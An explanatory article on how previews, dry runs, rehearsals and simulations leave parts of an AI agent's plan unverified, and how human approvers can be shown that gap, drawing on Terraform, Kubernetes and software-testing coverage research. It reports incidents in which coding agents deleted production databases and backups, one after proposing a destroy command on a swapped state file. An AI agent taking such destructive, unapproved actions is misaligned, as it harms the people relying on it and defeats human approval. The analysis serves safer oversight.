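# Showing Human Approvers the Unverified Part of an AI Agent's Plan

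## What does it mean for part of an agent's plan to be unverified?

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that carries out tasks by acting on other software, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving data. It often has to ask a person for approval before doing something with serious consequences. That person usually sees a plan and some evidence that it will work, such as a list of the changes it would make or the result of a trial run, but the evidence rarely covers everything. Anyone who approves the plan also approves the unverified remainder, which is whatever in the plan no check has examined. This remainder may consist of actions, conditions or kinds of harm.

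### Agents, plans and approvers

Researchers do not agree on a definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its Claude models, uses a practical definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling other programs or messaging other agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, emphasizes that agents can act in the world with limited human oversight. Both points matter for approval because tools make an agent's mistakes more harmful, and limited oversight means that a person may not look again after approving the plan.

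*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on agents that run on large language models, defines a plan as a finite sequence π = (a₁, …, aₙ). Each aᵢ is a concrete action that one of the agent's tools can perform, and each has a state sᵢ, the situation just before that action runs. Verifying the plan against a safety property φ (say, that the agent logs in before it reads any data) means determining whether π satisfies φ.

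This definition doesn't quite fit real agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a system in which a language model decides, while the system is running, which actions to take, in what order, and how many. If so, there may be no finished sequence to approve. A usable definition of a plan therefore has to include all the actions an agent intends to take, even those it will settle only as it goes.

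The approver is the person who decides whether the agent may carry out a plan or a single action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that on several commercial platforms, the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, applies a similar process to whole plans. In its plan mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, while the software ordinarily blocks edits until the user approves. The user can send the agent back to planning, approve the plan but keep reviewing every edit, or approve it and let the agent work without routine prompts. In the last case, a single approval covers nearly everything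 in the plan, except actions that a second AI model blocks.

Above all, an approver needs to know whether an action can be undone. *Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent system designed for human supervision, labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. It asks the user about every file upload, scrolls pages without asking, and uses a language model to decide whether to ask before clicking a button.

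Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests from an agent to one of its tools), and 0.8% were classed as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call in isolation, so the figure does not show how many plans contain at least one irreversible action. That share could be much larger. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 27% of plans with 40 actions would include at least one, although irreversible actions are surely not spread independently across plans.

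### Previews, simulations and evaluations

A preview describes what an action would change without making the change, such as a list of the records that a command would delete. A simulation runs the actions in a copy or a model of the real system. The copy might be a duplicate database, and the model might be only a language model's guess at what would happen. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that is about to click "Purchase" and can first have a helper system predict the page that would follow. If the predicted page contains an error message or an unwanted charge, the agent can change course before acting on the real site. This simulation produces a preview, so the two can overlap.

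An evaluation tests an agent on sample tasks to learn how it behaves in general. *ClawsBench* (2026), for instance, tests agents in imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack, because trials on live accounts risk irreversible errors. The evaluation takes place in a simulation, so it is easy to confuse with a check of a specific plan. A good score gives an approver some reason to expect competent work on similar tasks, but it does not show whether today's plan names the right customer list.

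All of these can contribute to verification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines verification in its glossary as providing justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification, which defines what the system should do. This covers both formal proofs and modest tests. Proofs are scarce for agents, and Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole-task plan. An approver will therefore usually have only a partial check, and it matters how the check is partial.

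### How a check can be partial

The simplest way for part of a plan to go unverified is for a test to skip some actions. For example, a rehearsal of an online order might run every step except the payment. Developers may skip actions on purpose. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes Snowglobe, a simulator that tests customer-service agents without access to their real tools. When the agent calls a tool, another AI agent makes up a reply in the right format. The designers wanted to see how the agent handles a conversation, and they left the testing of the tools to other methods. This is sensible as long as nobody later treats a pass as evidence that the tools, such as refund software, work.

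Individual actions can also go unverified without anyone having chosen this. *Kepler* (2026) presents a system for agents that play ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for testing AI. Before each move, the software tries to predict the next screen using the agent's own simulation of the game. If the real screen contradicts the prediction, the software cancels the rest of the plan. If the simulation makes no prediction, the move goes ahead labeled UNVERIFIED, and a mistaken plan can continue past it. A prediction may also cover only part of the screen, leaving the move partly checked.

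A check can run under conditions that differ from the real ones. For example, an update may work on a test server with ten users and fail on the live server with ten thousand. Much smaller differences can also cause failures. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 640 edits to program code across 224 files. When the edits located their target by line number and the text had shifted by one line, they corrupted 99.1% of the files without an error message. Someone who had previewed those edits on the unshifted files would have seen nothing wrong.

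People who build copies of real systems work to find how the copies differ from the originals. *ClawsBench* compared its imitation services with recorded responses from real accounts, fixed 11 recurring classes of bug, and documented 65 quirks across the five services. A copy built in a hurry would probably miss many of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evaluation gap" when it affects evaluations. Tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be, because they do not capture the full complexity of real tasks. Conditions may differ even more from the real ones when the agent imagines them itself. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated household, warns that overly optimistic simulations can lead an agent to attempt actions that are not yet possible.

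Other checks look for only some kinds of harm. A checker may confirm that a deletion command is well formed without checking whether it names the right folder, so a valid command can still destroy the wrong data. Althoubi also built a checker of roughly this sort, for commands that an agent types to an operating system. Across 9,930 commands and 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Those are good results for a checker meant to find faulty syntax, missing programs and options that do not exist.

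Checks on single actions are also likely to miss harm that comes from the order or combination of actions. Dantas and colleagues point out that a plan's effects can each seem plausible but be catastrophic together, and they rank the safety of whole plans among the most important open problems in the field. So part of a plan may remain unverified even after someone has checked every action in it.

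### Coverage, adequacy and residual risk

Software testers have dealt with partial checks for half a century, and their vocabulary applies well to agents' plans. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, opens with that remark and then describes what testers can measure instead.

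One such measure is coverage, the share of some stated total, or denominator, that a check has examined. Software testers may count the program statements their tests have run, or the branches, which are points where the program can go one way or another. The same tests can score quite differently on the two counts. With an agent's plan, the denominator might be all the actions or only the irreversible ones, and readers need to know which to interpret a coverage figure.

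An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a set of checks is enough. Zhu and colleagues define it in two forms. As a stopping rule, it is a function C(p, s, t) that takes a program p, its specification s and a set of tests t, and returns true if the tests are enough and false if they are not. As a measurement, it takes the same inputs and returns a degree of adequacy between 0 and 1. Choosing a threshold r turns the measurement into a stopping rule that accepts the tests when the degree of adequacy is at least r. For an agent's plan, p is the plan, s is what the approver wants from it, and t is the set of checks. The definition does not set r, so somebody has to decide how much checking a given plan needs.

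Coverage also differs from risk. *Residual risk*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the usual definition in security as the portion of risk that remains after security measures. For an agent's plan, residual risk is the chance and size of the harm that remain after the checks. The analogy is slightly loose because a check, unlike a lock on a door, lowers risk only if someone repairs or refuses the plan because of the result.

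Residual risk isn't necessarily proportional to how much of the plan is unverified, either. A single unchecked deletion may carry most of a plan's risk, while ten unchecked actions that only read files may carry almost none. Actions that have passed a check still carry some risk, because the check may have run under the wrong conditions or tested for the wrong harm.

### An example: moving a database in 40 actions

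In a hypothetical case, a company wants an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent proposes a plan of 40 actions and has already tested part of it on last night's copy of the old database.

| Actions | What they are | Rehearsal | Can anyone undo them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Steps of the move that can run on the copy | Passed | Yes |
| 5 | Emails through an outside service that has no test mode | Not run | No |
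| 4 | Steps whose targets depend on earlier results | Not run | Yes |
| 1 | Deletion of the old database | Left out | No |

The agent now asks for approval and accurately reports that 30 of 40 actions passed. The rehearsal covered only those 30, which include none of the six irreversible actions (the five emails and the deletion), so the report contains no information about whether those six would work as intended.

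The thirty passes also have limits. The rehearsal ran on last night's copy, which is already out of date because it doesn't include a customer who signed up this morning. A pass also covers only the harms that the rehearsal checked for. If it only compared the number of records before and after, it would have missed a setting that lets every employee read them.

The four steps with unsettled targets are not yet concrete actions in Dantas and colleagues' sense of the term, and until the earlier results are in, nobody can say exactly what an approver would be agreeing to. The danger of the deletion depends on the rest of the plan. The company loses little if the new database is complete, but if an earlier step has failed unnoticed, the deletion may remove the only good copy of the newest records.

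Vendors already treat this kind of job with caution. When Claude Code works without routine prompts, Anthropic has it block by default both production migrations, such as moves of live data, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. But a block only returns the decision to a person, who in this case has a plan of 40 actions and a report on 30 of them. The remaining questions are how to measure the other ten actions and how to show them to the approver.

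## Why do previews and simulations leave part of a plan uncovered?

Previews and simulations are safe because they don't carry out the real action, which is also why they miss part of a plan. Some results exist only after the real action has run, and some actions have no harmless version to try. How much the approver learns about these gaps depends on what the tool outputs when it reaches something it can't examine.

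### Dry runs in infrastructure tools

In a dry run, a tool previews an action by processing it as usual without making the change. People who manage servers have relied on dry runs for years, and agents now use the same tools.

HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers, databases and other cloud resources from a written configuration. Its plan command compares the configuration with a state file, Terraform's record of what already exists, and lists what it would create, change or delete. Some values in the list don't exist yet, such as the ID that a cloud service will assign to a new server. According to HashiCorp's *References to Named Values*, Terraform fills these blanks with a placeholder shown as "(known after apply)". Anything Terraform calculates from an unknown value is also marked as unknown, so a reader can see how far the uncertainty reaches. Terraform's *resource instance change lifecycle*,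 a technical document, requires the plug-ins that connect Terraform to cloud services to mark any value they cannot predict.

The marks don't catch every error, and some are false alarms. Terraform may not detect a wrongly used unknown value until the real run, which then fails. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes plans that list updates which never happen. This happens because Terraform has to reread some information later and marks everything that depends on it as a possible change.

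A preview can also omit whole steps. Terraform Stacks, a feature for managing linked groups of resources, defers any change that depends on something not yet built. HashiCorp's *Review deployment runs* explains that the interface notifies the user of deferred changes, and that approving the plan triggers a follow-up plan. The software replans after each step until a plan is empty. By default, every plan except an empty one needs a person's approval.

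Other programs can also read these gaps. According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, the machine-readable plan has a "complete" flag, which is true if the real system is expected to match the configuration after the plan is applied. According to a comment in Terraform's code, the flag is false when the plan has deferred changes or when the user has restricted it to selected resources. Each condition that the configuration tests has a status of pass, fail, error or unknown, where unknown means that the result will be available only after the change. However, the machine-readable plan also has a simpler summary of planned values, in which an unknown value looks the same as one that nobody set, so an approval screen built from that summary would not show which values are unknown.

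Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, is stricter. In a server-side dry run, the server processes a request as usual but stops just before storing the result. This processing includes admission controllers, components that check or alter requests, and a few of them have side effects. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the dry run fails if the real request would trigger one of these. The user gets an error instead of a preview, so they wouldn't mistake the result for a pass. In 2020, a user reported to Red Hat that a dry run of even a minimal "hello" program failed because one component "does not support dry run".

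A successful dry run still has gaps, and Kubernetes is less helpful than Terraform in showing them. Its response looks the same as a real one, with names, IDs and network addresses filled in, but the real run will probably generate different values. The warning against relying on them appears only in the documentation. According to the documentation for Knative, a project built on Kubernetes, a dry run also doesn't start any programs or contact external systems. A request can therefore pass even if the program it launches would crash immediately. Kubernetes also handles each object in a separate request, and a dry run stores nothing, so a request that depends on an earlier one in the same batch is tested without the earlier one's changes.

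Ansible, which runs lists of tasks on remote machines, is the most permissive of these tools. Each task uses a module, a small program for one kind of job. In check mode, modules that support the feature report what they would have changed. The rest "report nothing and do nothing", according to Ansible's *Validating tasks*. Tasks whose conditions depend on the results of earlier tasks also produce no output. The most important gap is probably the module that runs arbitrary commands. Ansible lists this module's support for check mode as partial because Ansible has no general way to preview an arbitrary command.

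Check mode sometimes reports that it has skipped a task. In a 2018 bug report to Red Hat, a skipped command produced a message that its module did not support check mode, and a later task failed because it needed the command's result. More worryingly, check mode sometimes makes real changes. Task authors can set a task to run for real even during a check, and Red Hat's *vmware_rest does not respect check mode* describes a module that changed live systems when the user had asked only for a check.

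Suppose the five emails in the database example went through tools like these. A tool that behaved like Terraform would list all five and mark whatever it could not fill in. One that behaved like Kubernetes would return an error, so the approver would know that the emails had not been previewed. With one that behaved like Ansible, the approver might see a clean report on everything else and never think about the emails. Marking the gap is the most useful of the three, provided that the mark reaches the approver. Returning an error is safe, but people in a hurry may be tempted to skip the preview altogether.

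### When the preview starts from the wrong place

Every mark in a Terraform plan depends on the state file, which Terraform treats as correct, so the plan cannot show that the file is incomplete. The owner of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, learned this on February 26, 2026, and described it, as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

The owner had asked Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, working from a new computer that lacked the state file. Without that record of existing resources, Terraform planned to create everything from scratch. The owner noticed the long list and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates, which the agent began to delete. Meanwhile, the owner fetched an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that described the live course platform.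 The agent then proposed Terraform's destroy command as a cleaner way to finish. The owner let it run, believing it would remove only the duplicates, but it deleted the live database and its automatic backups. Amazon restored the data about 24 hours later from a snapshot that the owner couldn't see.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the owner recalled telling the agent to delete only the new resources and to show the list first. The owner gave that instruction before the state file changed, and nobody reviewed a preview of the destroy command itself. A fresh preview would probably have listed the live database, so the case is evidence against relying on an old preview more than against previews in general.

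### Rehearsals on a copy

A rehearsal on a copy can reveal a crash or a slow query that a dry run would miss, because the agent actually performs the actions. But the copy starts going out of date as soon as someone makes it.

After the loss, the owner of DataTalks.Club set up a nightly process that builds a new copy of the database from a backup made at about 2 a.m. A program then runs one simple query, such as counting the records in a table, to confirm that the copy works. This is a sensible test of the backups, but if an agent rehearsed a migration on that copy in the evening, the data would be most of a day old, and the count would not show whether the records were correct.

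Even a perfectly fresh copy leaves out the future. *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of driving agents in a simulated city, makes this explicit in a tool called SimAct. At time t, SimAct copies the current state of the city, sₜ, and combines it with a forecast, ω̂ₜ, that holds only what the agent could know, such as typical traffic and incidents already seen. It then plays each candidate plan pᵢ to the end of the day:

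ξ̂ᵢ = Exec(pᵢ; sₜ, ω̂ₜ)

The result, ξ̂ᵢ, is a predicted day. Among the plans that complete the day's tasks, SimAct recommends the one with the lowest cost. If an accident blocks a road an hour later, the real world no longer matches ω̂ₜ, and the prediction may fail even if the copy of sₜ was exact. The agent therefore has to simulate again after any deviation. SimAct also reports only certain outcomes for each plan, such as lateness, spending and remaining energy, so a plan could do badly in a way the report doesn't show.

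The rehearsal in the database example includes no forecast at all, so it ignores whatever customers will do while the move is under way.

Some tools can at least detect that a preview has gone out of date. When a client replaces an existing object in Kubernetes, the request includes the version of the object that the client last read. If the object has changed since then, the server rejects the request with a conflict error. This check covers only that object, not the plan's other assumptions.

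### Simulations by a language model

A language model can imitate a system that nobody can copy. ToolEmu, a 2023 system by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate tools' outputs, so researchers could look for dangerous behavior in agents without building each tool. By 2026, developers were training world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) presents one for Microsoft Office that first describes in words what an action would change and then draws the next screen. The model's developers trained it on recordings of agents using the real programs. On a range of Office tasks, agents made better decisions when they could compare simulated results before acting.

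A language model can fill every gap in a prediction with something plausible, which is a problem for an approver. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reproduces a prompt for predicting how a screen will change after an action. The prompt instructs the model to be as comprehensive and detailed as possible and to output only the changes. It includes no instructions for changes the model cannot predict. Where Terraform would print a placeholder, a model with this prompt is likely to print a guess that looks just like the rest of the prediction.

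*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a family of language-based world models, addresses some of this in its guidance for judging predictions. It says a strong prediction is "not just a plausible desktop story". It also singles out stale-state errors, in which the prediction mostly repeats the previous screen although the real one has changed. Such an error would be especially bad in a preview for approval, because it would make a destructive action look as if it did almost nothing.

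*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* compared such predictions from three models with the true results at 1,590 decision points in a text-based household. Llama-8B, the smallest model, predicted success for 86% of the actions that failed. In one case, an agent already standing at a garbage can simulated walking to it, and the simulation described arriving and finding a CD, but the environment returned "Nothing happens."

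Simulation still raised the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on whole tasks from 81.3% to 90.3%, although two-thirds of the targets it predicted were not there. The researchers attribute this gain to the act of writing a simulation, which helps an agent recall information it already has about each option. If they are right, better performance with a simulator is weak evidence that its predictions are accurate enough to show to an approver. Much larger models may well predict more accurately.

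A simulator's accuracy also depends on how much information it has about the system. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the result of an agent's action when given the current state and the tool's code. Its developers caution that systems with implicit rules need separate validation. The outside email service in the database example is likely such a system, since the company probably can't read the service's code. A simulator with an excellent score on this test could therefore still be wrong about the five emails.

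### Why a plan can work in the model and fail in the world

Suppose a model M predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. Starting from an assumed state ŝ₁, it predicts ŝ₂ = M(ŝ₁, a₁), then ŝ₃ = M(ŝ₂, a₂), and so on to the end of the plan. If the last state meets the goal, the plan succeeds in the simulation. It will also succeed in the real system if ŝ₁ matches the real starting state and M predicts the result of every action correctly. Developers can test M against actions they have already recorded, but a plan often includes an action they haven't recorded, such as deleting a particular database.

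A model that correctly predicts every recorded step may also have failed to identify the goal, as Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) point out in *Tycho*. They compared several ways for an agent to build a model of a puzzle game in ARC-AGI-3. One method, which repaired the model automatically whenever a prediction failed, reproduced past moves much more accurately than the others. Yet the agent averaged 83.07 with this method on a measure of efficiency relative to humans, compared with 88.49 when it could decide for itself when to request work on the model. Newer AI models have since averaged at least 98.68 under every method, almost closing the gap, so capable agents can largely overcome the problem in these games.

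Missing facts cause another kind of failure. Classical planning software makes a closed-world assumption, treating anything not recorded as true as false. If nobody has recorded that a pot is made of metal, such a checker will let a robot put it in the microwave. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for household robots that instead makes an open-world assumption, treating unrecorded facts as unknown. It classifies a plan as SAFE, UNSAFE or UNKNOWN. When the verdict is UNKNOWN, it asks the user a question and records the answer. In tests on home safety tasks, the system eliminated hazardous actions and met 77.3% of the goal conditions. It still depends on a list of safety rules, so it would presumably miss a danger that no rule covers.

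### Stopping at the first mismatch

Since any model may be wrong, a system can keep checking its predictions while the plan runs, as Kepler does in its puzzle games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a similar program, called a plan executor, which stops at the first mismatch and saves the evidence for the agent to inspect. If an executor for the database move predicted 50,000 records after the copying step but found 49,990, it would stop before the deletion.

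This tests the model on each action, but the comparison comes after the action is complete. That is soon enough when someone can undo the action. In April 2026, an agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted a company's production database and all its backups, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). An executor that noticed the mismatch afterward could not have saved the data.

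An executor detects only differences in what it observes, so one that only counts records would miss a wrong access setting. It must also be the only route to the real system. Rodionov's agent had direct access to the game and could have bypassed the executor, and only its instructions required it to stop at a mismatch.

### Plans with no fixed list of actions

Terraform normally requires the number of copies of a resource to be set during planning, so that number cannot depend on an unknown value. The list of resources is therefore definite even if some of their details are still unknown. Agents' plans usually have no such rule. An instruction like "repair any records that fail to copy" might lead to no actions or to thousands. A plan with k separate yes-or-no decisions can unfold in as many as 2ᵏ ways (1,024 for ten decisions), and a rehearsal follows only one of them. If the agent may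 keep trying until a test passes, the number of actions has no upper limit.

Agents also revise their plans. When an executor stops at a mismatch, the agent has to decide what to do next, but the approver has seen only the original plan. Terraform Stacks handles this fairly well because it puts the remaining changes into a new plan that a person can review. An agent with one broad approval may carry on without another review. At DataTalks.Club, the agent revised its plan by replacing a series of individual deletions with a single destroy command, which kept the stated purpose but completely changed what would be deleted.

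### The ten unchecked actions, sorted by cause

The rehearsal in the database example missed ten of the 40 actions, for three different reasons.

| Unchecked actions | Why the rehearsal missed them | What a further check could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 emails | The outside service has no test mode | The wording and the recipients, but not the delivery |
| 4 steps with unsettled targets | The results that determine the targets do not exist yet | The exact targets, once the earlier steps have run |
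| 1 deletion of the old database | Someone left it out of the rehearsal | Whether the command works on a copy, but not whether the new database is complete |

The four steps are like values marked "(known after apply)" in a Terraform plan. The agent could try them on the copy, but the live system may give different results and therefore different targets. If the agent pauses after running the earlier steps on the live system, it can present these four as ordinary actions with definite targets.

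Waiting does not help with the emails, because no one can confirm that the service sends each message once, to the right person, until it sends them. The agent can still show the approver the exact text and the list of addresses in advance, which would catch the most embarrassing mistakes.

The agent could have rehearsed the deletion by deleting the copy at the end of the trial. That would reveal a misspelled name or a missing permission, but not whether the new database holds every live record, because that depends on how the rest of the move goes. Somebody has to check that on the live system, after the records have moved and just before the deletion.

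## How is coverage of a plan counted, and when is it enough?

In the database example, coverage is 75% when counted over all actions (30 of 40) but 0% when counted over only the irreversible ones (0 of 6). Software testers have studied how to choose between such measures and how to decide when a set of tests is enough. Most of their ideas also apply to plans, with a few important exceptions.

### What would make a set of tests enough?

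Ideally, a program that passed its tests would have no errors. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, proved that tests can achieve this if their adequacy criterion is reliable and valid. As Zhu and colleagues explain, a criterion is reliable if a program that passes one test set satisfying the criterion passes every such set. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set satisfying the criterion can reveal that error.

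Suppose a program with an error passes a test set that satisfies a reliable and valid criterion. Because the criterion is valid, the program must fail some other test set that satisfies it. But because the criterion is also reliable, the program must pass that test set too. This is a contradiction, so a program that passes such a test set has no error.

William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion guarantees both properties, and testers have mostly looked for practical approximations since then. Reliability alone is of little use. For example, a rehearsal that only compares record counts is perfectly reliable about a wrong access setting, because it always misses the problem.

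In 1986, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker proposed axioms that any sensible criterion should satisfy. For example, every program should have some adequate test set, an empty test set should never be adequate, and adding tests to an adequate set should leave it adequate. Under another axiom, testing each part of a program adequately is not enough to test the whole adequately. Critics questioned how useful the axioms were, since the axioms can't distinguish most criteria from one another.

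The axioms do help identify bad rules for plans. "Rehearse every action" is a bad rule for the database move because the email service has no test mode, so no set of rehearsals could satisfy it. Testers have a similar problem with code that can never run, and they often solve it by counting only the code that can. If the company left the emails out of its count too, coverage would rise to 30/35, or about 86%. But unlike code that can never run, the emails could do harm, because they will go to real customers.

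Weyuker also argued that adequacy should not depend on whether the program passes its tests. Pezzè and Young (2007), in lecture slides on testing, instead define a criterion as satisfied only if every test succeeds. Weyuker's version is probably clearer for an approver, because it distinguishes an action that failed its rehearsal from one that nobody rehearsed.

### Statements, branches and conditions

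Suppose the agent uses a short program to decide whether it may delete the old database. The program should allow this only if the new database has the right number of records and the right access settings.

```
1  safe = true
2  if counts_match and access_ok:
3      safe = true
4  return safe
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute. One test in which both conditions are true runs all four lines, so statement coverage is 100%, and the program returns the correct answer. But line 1 should set "safe" to false, and because it doesn't, the program approves the deletion every time.

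Branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests take. The single test takes one of the two branches at line 2, so branch coverage is 50%. A second test, in which both conditions are false, raises it to 100% and reveals the fault.

Suppose someone corrects line 1 but types "or" instead of "and" in line 2. The same two tests would pass, with full branch coverage, because the fault matters only when exactly one condition is true.

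| Counts match | Access settings right | Correct answer | Answer with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Delete | Delete |
| No | No | Don't delete | Don't delete |
| Yes | No | Don't delete | Delete |
| No | Yes | Don't delete | Delete |

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter because the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For the program with "or", MC/DC requires the last three tests in the table, and two of them reveal the fault.

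None of these measures can detect what the programmer forgot. If the deletion should also require a recent backup but the program never checks for one, its tests could still reach 100% on all three. Coverage of a plan has the same weakness, because counting the 40 actions won't show that the agent forgot a 41st, such as copying the records of the customer who signed up this morning.

### Testing the tests

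A set of tests could run the whole program above without checking its result. Mutation testing addresses this by planting small faults in copies of a program, called mutants, and counting how many the tests detect, or "kill". The two tests with full branch coverage fail to kill the mutant made by changing "and" to "or", so the tester knows to add another test.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up by one and stops when the count equals 10. Changing "equals" to "is at least" doesn't affect when the loop stops. Testers should leave these equivalent mutants out of the total, but no algorithm can identify all of them, so the total is uncertain even for this measure.

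Mutation testing could also work on a rehearsal. Someone could remove ten records from the new database, or let every employee read it, and then see whether the rehearsal's checks detect the fault. The company could then judge how much to trust the 30 passes, which it can't do from the coverage figure.

### Does high coverage mean that tests find faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied this question with five large Java programs, the biggest with about 724,000 lines of code. For each program, they drew 1,000 random sets of 3 of the developers' own tests, 1,000 sets of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, up to sets of 3,000 where the program had enough tests. This gave 31,000 sets in total. For each set, they measured three kinds of coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

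Across test sets of all sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of all mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the sets identically. But larger sets tend to have higher coverage and also kill more mutants. Among sets of equal size, the correlation was always lower, and typically low to moderate. For Joda Time, a program that handles dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage were hardly more informative than statement coverage.

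Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage may indicate inadequate tests, but high coverage does not indicate good ones, so a fixed percentage makes a poor target.

Gopinath and colleagues (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, reached a more favorable conclusion at the same conference. They compared the test suites of 250 Java projects with one another, because a developer usually has one suite and wants to know whether it is good. Statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed better than block, branch or path coverage did. Adding the number of tests to the statistical model didn't improve it. Inozemtseva and Holmes responded that this might only be because the number of tests is so closely related to coverage.

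Gopinath and Holmes later worked on the disagreement together, with Chen and other colleagues. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), they argue that comparing random test sets of equal size is misleading. Developers write tests to exercise particular behavior, not to reach a certain number, and both the number of tests and the coverage grow as a result. Holding the number of tests fixed therefore weakens the apparent effect of coverage.

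There is also a statistical problem when the outcome is a simple yes or no, such as whether a test set detects one particular fault. If a share p of the test sets detect the fault and coverage follows a normal distribution, the correlation between the two cannot exceed

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. This limit is about 0.80 when p is 0.5 and only 0.58 when p is 0.9, so even the strongest possible relationship can look moderate. The problem mainly affects a 2018 study of real faults by Papadakis and colleagues. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of mutants killed, which is not a yes-or-no outcome.

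Chen and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 231 real faults. They built test sets by picking tests at random and keeping only those that covered something new, and repeated this 100 times for each fault. On average, these sets were more likely to detect the fault than random sets of the same size. Aiming for full coverage first and then for killing mutants worked best. But reaching full coverage was not a good reason to stop adding tests. When they reduced test sets that detected a fault to just enough tests for full coverage, the sets became much less likely to detect it. Sets reduced to just enough tests to kill the same mutants mostly still detected it.

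These results are fairly consistent with each other if coverage is better for choosing the next check than for grading the checks already made. *Structural Testing*, a chapter of Pezzè and Young's textbook, similarly advises looking at what remains uncovered. This evidence all comes from ordinary programs, and agents' plans may behave differently. Still, an approver would probably learn more from a list of the ten unchecked actions than from the 75% figure.

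### Explaining the uncovered code in aviation

The aviation industry makes developers account for uncovered code. Its main software standard, DO-178C, requires them to base every test on a requirement, a statement of what the software should do. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the standard, developers first check whether their tests cover all the requirements, and then which parts of the code those tests run. The most critical software needs MC/DC, and less critical software needs weaker kinds of coverage.

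Only tests based on requirements count toward code coverage, so developers can't fix a gap by writing a test just to run the untested lines. They have to find out why none of the requirements led to that code. *SWE-189*, NASA's similar rule for its own software, lists four possible reasons, and the project manager must act on each. All four have equivalents in an agent's plan.

| Why no test ran the code | A similar case in the database move |
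|---|---|
| A test is missing | The rehearsal left out the deletion |
| A requirement is missing | The agent plans a useful backup that nobody requested |
| The code serves no purpose | The agent plans to delete an unrelated archive |
| The code is for other configurations | The plan has steps for reversing the move, which run only if it fails |

The deletion of the unrelated archive is perhaps the most important case. A rehearsal could run it successfully, and a simple count of actions would include it as covered. Someone would notice the problem only by comparing each action with what the company had requested.

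When developers cannot fully test a safety-critical component, NASA also expects them to explain why in writing and assess the risk of the uncovered code. The company could do the same for the five emails, which nobody can rehearse.

DO-178C also requires developers of the most critical software to check for instructions that the compiler added on its own when turning their code into a runnable program. Similarly, a single action in an agent's plan may run a script that changes thousands of records, so counting it as one action hides most of what it does.

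Inozemtseva and Holmes suspect that requiring MC/DC raises costs without necessarily improving quality. They may be right about MC/DC as a target, but they studied how well coverage predicts fault detection, not whether explaining the uncovered code helps. Those explanations seem to be the more valuable part of the aviation practice.

### Counting the rules that an agent must follow

Developers often give agents skills, which are written instructions for a particular kind of task. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) measured how many of these instructions get tested. They extracted 4,283 rules from 202 skills and wrote each as a condition and a required behavior. For instance, when an agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it must use Excel formulas.

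A test covers this rule only if the agent adds calculated values. The agent passes if it uses formulas and fails if it calculates the values elsewhere and pastes them in. Both results count as coverage because both show how the agent behaves when the rule applies. If the agent never adds a calculated value, it hasn't broken the rule, but the test doesn't show whether the agent would follow it.

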